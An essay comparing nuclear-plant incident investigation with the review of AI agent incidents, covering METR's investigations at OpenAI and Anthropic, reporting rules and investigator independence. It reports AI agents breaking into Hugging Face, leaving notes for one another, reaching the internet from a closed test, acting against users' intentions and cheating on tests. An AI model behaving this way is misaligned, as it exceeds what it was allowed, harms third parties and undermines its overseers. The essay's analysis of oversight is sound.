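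Anthropic could not have fixed its problem by copying OpenAI's repairs, because OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw, whereas the Claude models had used a connection that was open by mistake. But Anthropic could still check whether any of its models had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be closed. This suggests that developers can learn from an incident whose technical cause they don't share, provided they hear about it. In this case they heard because Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion. OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to publish a near-miss that stayed inside the company.

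Developers do not seem to share many near-misses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside their own companies. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents. Participating companies shared the other two anonymously.

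Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. That probably has more to do with how much Anthropic discloses than with how its agents behave. METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, but METR cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or did not report.

An anonymous case also lacks the contact name that Carroll considers so useful in a nuclear industry notice. Another developer can read what the agent did but can't call anyone to ask how staff noticed it or what they tried first. But companies may be unwilling to share cases unless they are anonymous. When American utilities founded INPO, they seldom competed for the same customers, and all of them stood to suffer from another accident. AI developers compete directly, and a detailed account of an incident can reveal what a company is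 working on.

### Reporting rules that require harm

Legislators can make companies report incidents they would rather keep private, but many of the current rules apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, conclude this about both the EU AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI models. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as a critical safety incident only if harm follows. A developer may notice the theft immediately but never learn of the harm, which happens in other people's systems. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

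A rule that requires confirmed harm would probably not have obliged OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May and June. Gomez and colleagues identify one exception in SB 53, for models that deceive their developer to subvert controls, but it is debatable whether agents leaving notes for one another would qualify. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible.

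Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that would trigger escalation even without confirmed harm, including a developer's loss of control over a model. They also propose that reviewers group small incidents that share a root cause and assess them together, as EU rules already require of financial firms. If OpenAI had done this, it could have put the observations from late May, June 27 and July 5 in one file, where they would have looked much more alarming than the July outage did alone. But someone would first have had to recognize that the observations were related.

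Lower thresholds would also produce many more reports. METR found over 100 solutions it judged to be cheating in its own tests, and a regulator receiving every such case might struggle to find the important ones. A separate category for near-misses only partly helps. When Gomez and colleagues applied their framework to ten incidents, it flagged an exposed database on a platform for AI agents but discarded an alleged ricin plot that they had labelled a near-miss.

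## Who controls the review and what is done with it

A plant may change nothing even after staff notice a warning, report it and trace its causes, because someone still has to approve the corrective actions and pay for them. At the nuclear plant in Carroll's 1998 paper, investigators normally needed the responsible manager to agree to the corrective actions. Carroll saw this as a weakness of the programme, along with its narrow categories of cause.

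The practice had a sensible purpose, since managers who have agreed to an action have a stake in carrying it out and may know of practical obstacles that the investigators missed. But investigators who need a manager's agreement soon learn to predict what the manager will accept. Carroll calls this the "acceptability heuristic", a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on how people behave when they must justify themselves to others. The heuristic tempts teams to sanitize their reports.

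Political logic can shape a report even when nobody lies, schemes or suppresses a finding. Suppose an investigator finds that a maintenance crew made a mistake because it was two people short. The investigator knows that the manager has just lost an argument over the budget, and so recommends reminding the crew to check its work. The manager approves, and may sincerely believe that investigators can write what they like.

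A reader could not tell this from a solution-driven search by the report alone. An investigator may leave out understaffing because they never thought of it or because the manager would refuse to hire. Better training might help in the first case but would do little in the second, since the investigator already knows the cause.

### The Self-Assessment Team

The plant also tried a much broader review. Its Self-Assessment Team examined more than 20 incidents, conducted over 250 interviews and identified 15 problems, which it sorted into three groups. Managers kept one group, the problems with management, to solve themselves, and the effort later faded.

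The team had avoided several of the faults Carroll found in ordinary reviews. It compared many incidents instead of looking for one root cause in each, and it was willing to criticize management. The trouble came after it reported, when managers took on the management problems themselves. They had a fair reason, since nobody else could change how they set priorities or divided responsibilities. But this left them to judge whether they had responded adequately to findings about themselves.

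Carroll's account does not establish why the effort faded. Managers may have wanted to protect themselves, been busy, or not known what to do about problems that no new procedure would solve. In any of these cases, it would have helped to give someone outside the management group the right to ask a year later what had changed.

### What teams and managers wanted from a report

Carroll later studied the relationship between investigators and managers more systematically. In *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries*, Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph (2002) examined 27 investigation teams at three nuclear plants. Each team had to report to management on the causes of a problem and corrective actions. The researchers gave questionnaires to the team members and to the managers who received the reports, and coded the reports' analyses and recommendations. Carroll had originally planned a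 larger database of several dozen teams from four nuclear and two chemical plants.

The reports varied in depth and creativity. Teams with more training and experience, and with more varied work backgrounds, tended to write better ones. This fits Carroll's view that a review benefits from including different groups, but the researchers did not assign people to teams at random. A manager who cares about a problem may pick a stronger and more varied team and also give it more time.

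Team members and managers both rated reports higher when the team had better access to information. Otherwise they valued different things. Team members gave higher ratings when they had found lessons that applied across the plant and when they had identified failed barriers that could have prevented the problem. Managers gave higher ratings when the team had more experience of investigations and when it proposed stronger corrective actions. A team could therefore be proud of exposing a plant-wide weakness while its manager was disappointed by the lack of definite recommendations.

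Carroll and his co-authors concluded that the reports were only partly effective as "boundary objects", meaning things that groups with different outlooks can use to reach a shared understanding and negotiate a plan. The journal version of the study, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Organizational Learning in Nuclear Power Plants*, treats the managers who commission and receive reports as a critical link between a team's learning and the plant's. A team may learn a great deal from an investigation without the plant changing at all.

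The managers liked strong corrective actions, which is slightly surprising given what Carroll had written about sanitized reports. Perhaps investigators censor themselves more than they need to. However, the managers could rate only the reports they received. If a team had dropped a finding because it expected a refusal, the omission would not have shown up in the managers' ratings or the researchers' coding of the text.

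### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Investigators who don't work for the managers concerned should find it easier to report unwelcome findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited in two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR. Their 91-page analysis came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report, according to Fortune (2026).

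Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clarify how it had put together the data and then to provide more complete records.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators had seven questions to answer, including how the agents collaborated and why they joined the attack. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation process, and its planned remediation. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

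They could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information. It limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, whereas their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so in the text. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments and valued that use at about $400,000.

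The date range left out the message board that an internal team had seen in late May. The June 27 alert fell within the range, but the seven questions were about agents, so the investigators had no mandate to ask why on-call staff let the test continue or who decided to resume testing on July 7. The agreement kept OpenAI's outside investigators from looking for management problems, whereas the team at the nuclear plant had identified such problems before managers took them over.

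The narrow scope may have innocent explanations. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation, and three people could hardly have examined the company's decisions in six days on top of more than a thousand very long records. They had to delegate much of the analysis of those records to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### The investigators' own account of the pressure on them

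In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The pressure METR describes closely resembles the acceptability heuristic, but METR told its readers about it, whereas a plant investigator who softens a report usually does not. Readers still cannot identify which sentences the pressure affected, but they can guess that any effect was towards gentler wording. Tone and emphasis are probably more vulnerable to it than the investigators' factual claims about what the agents did.

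Critics object that an investigation on these terms is not truly independent. METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and free use of models, while OpenAI gets credit for openness without submitting to full scrutiny. This objection is to the terms more than to the investigators' work. METR could remove part of the problem by paying for its experiments, if it could raise the money, but it would still need OpenAI's invitation to investigate.

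METR argues for accepting such terms on the grounds that companies will share more about serious incidents if sharing does not count against them, and that outsiders are especially useful early on. It knew it was getting less than a thorough inquiry would need. On July 28, the day before the first visit, it had published its proposals for such investigations, including the access they might require. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of that data to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

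The return visits are some evidence for METR's position. OpenAI supplied broader data because the investigators had pointed out gaps, and going back led the investigators to correct at least one misreading. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

The argument for early access is stronger for a first investigation than for a permanent arrangement. Wijk and colleagues call theirs an excellent precedent, but other developers could also copy its exclusions.

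### METR's agreement with Anthropic

On September 9, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. The published terms are broader than OpenAI's on several points.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement |
| Records | From June 26 to July 13, with few exceptions | Include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
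| Staff | Answered questions and collected data on request | May share confidential information with METR |

Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

Preparing for the investigation helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Its first search for incidents, in July, had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It might have discovered the gap anyway, but preparing records for an outside reader gave its staff a reason to check them again.

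METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026. Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but the work may have started later or the two sides may have extended it. The agreement is evidence of what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it is not yet known what METR will be able to publish.

In other METR work at Anthropic, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but had done neither. They had worked only from a report that Anthropic wrote, so they probably had little confidential information to reveal.

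In October Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

This deeper access came with more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had affected the evidence behind them.

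Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they can't check. One reason to trust it is that METR has published conclusions Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

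### Blame and the willingness to speak

Any investigator, inside or outside the organization, depends on people being willing to say what they know. Carroll cites aviation figures showing that reports of near-misses tripled when the people who made them received immunity, and fell by a factor of six when the immunity ended. If the fall began from the higher level, reports dropped to half of what they had been before immunity was offered.

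The actual number of near-misses is unlikely to have changed that much, so the figures probably reflect people's willingness to report. A manager who sees fewer reports may think an operation has become safer when its staff are just more afraid to report problems. But immunity can protect careless people, so reporting schemes often exclude deliberate wrongdoing from it.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised this problem in connection with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the three had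 done.

The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

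The public statements do not settle what happened. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company that trains advanced models has secrets that could do real damage in the wrong hands. But other employees will act on what they believe happened. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, someone who hears that a colleague lost a job over contacts with METR, and does not know which rule the colleague broke, has reason to tell the next investigator less.

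Clear permission in advance would reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic's agreement allows employees to share confidential information with METR. The main test will be whether Anthropic keeps that promise when an employee tells METR something that embarrasses a senior manager.

### Inspectors who need no invitation

At AI developers, as at the plants Carroll studied, the people who may have to change something have considerable control over the review. The political interests differ somewhat, though. Staff may find it easier to blame a model than a colleague, because a model has no job to lose. But the model is the company's product, which gives executives a reason to prefer a finding that the test was badly configured. Anthropic leaned towards operational failure in its first account and was much more critical of its models in its second, so commercial interest evidently did not decide what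 it finally published.

Nuclear plants also work under a long-established regulator. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating plants, and a plant manager cannot send them away for asking awkward questions. AI developers have no equivalent. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge should make it harder for a company to refuse them altogether, but a company that chooses its own evaluators can still favour agreeable ones.

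A resident inspector would not be enough to prevent sanitized reports. Investigators at the plant in Carroll's 1998 paper adjusted their recommendations to suit managers even though the plant had a regulator. Nuclear regulators mostly check whether a plant complies with safety requirements and leave management decisions to the company unless a serious incident has happened or seems imminent. An inspector might therefore confirm that a plant had completed every corrective action in a report without learning which actions the investigators had decided not to propose.

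Outside investigators also give up an advantage that Carroll valued in the plant's arrangement, where managers had agreed to the corrective actions and so had a reason to carry them out. METR had no part in OpenAI's remediation, so no manager at OpenAI had to commit to anything in response to its report. The terms also did not provide for METR to return months later and check whether OpenAI had made its planned changes.
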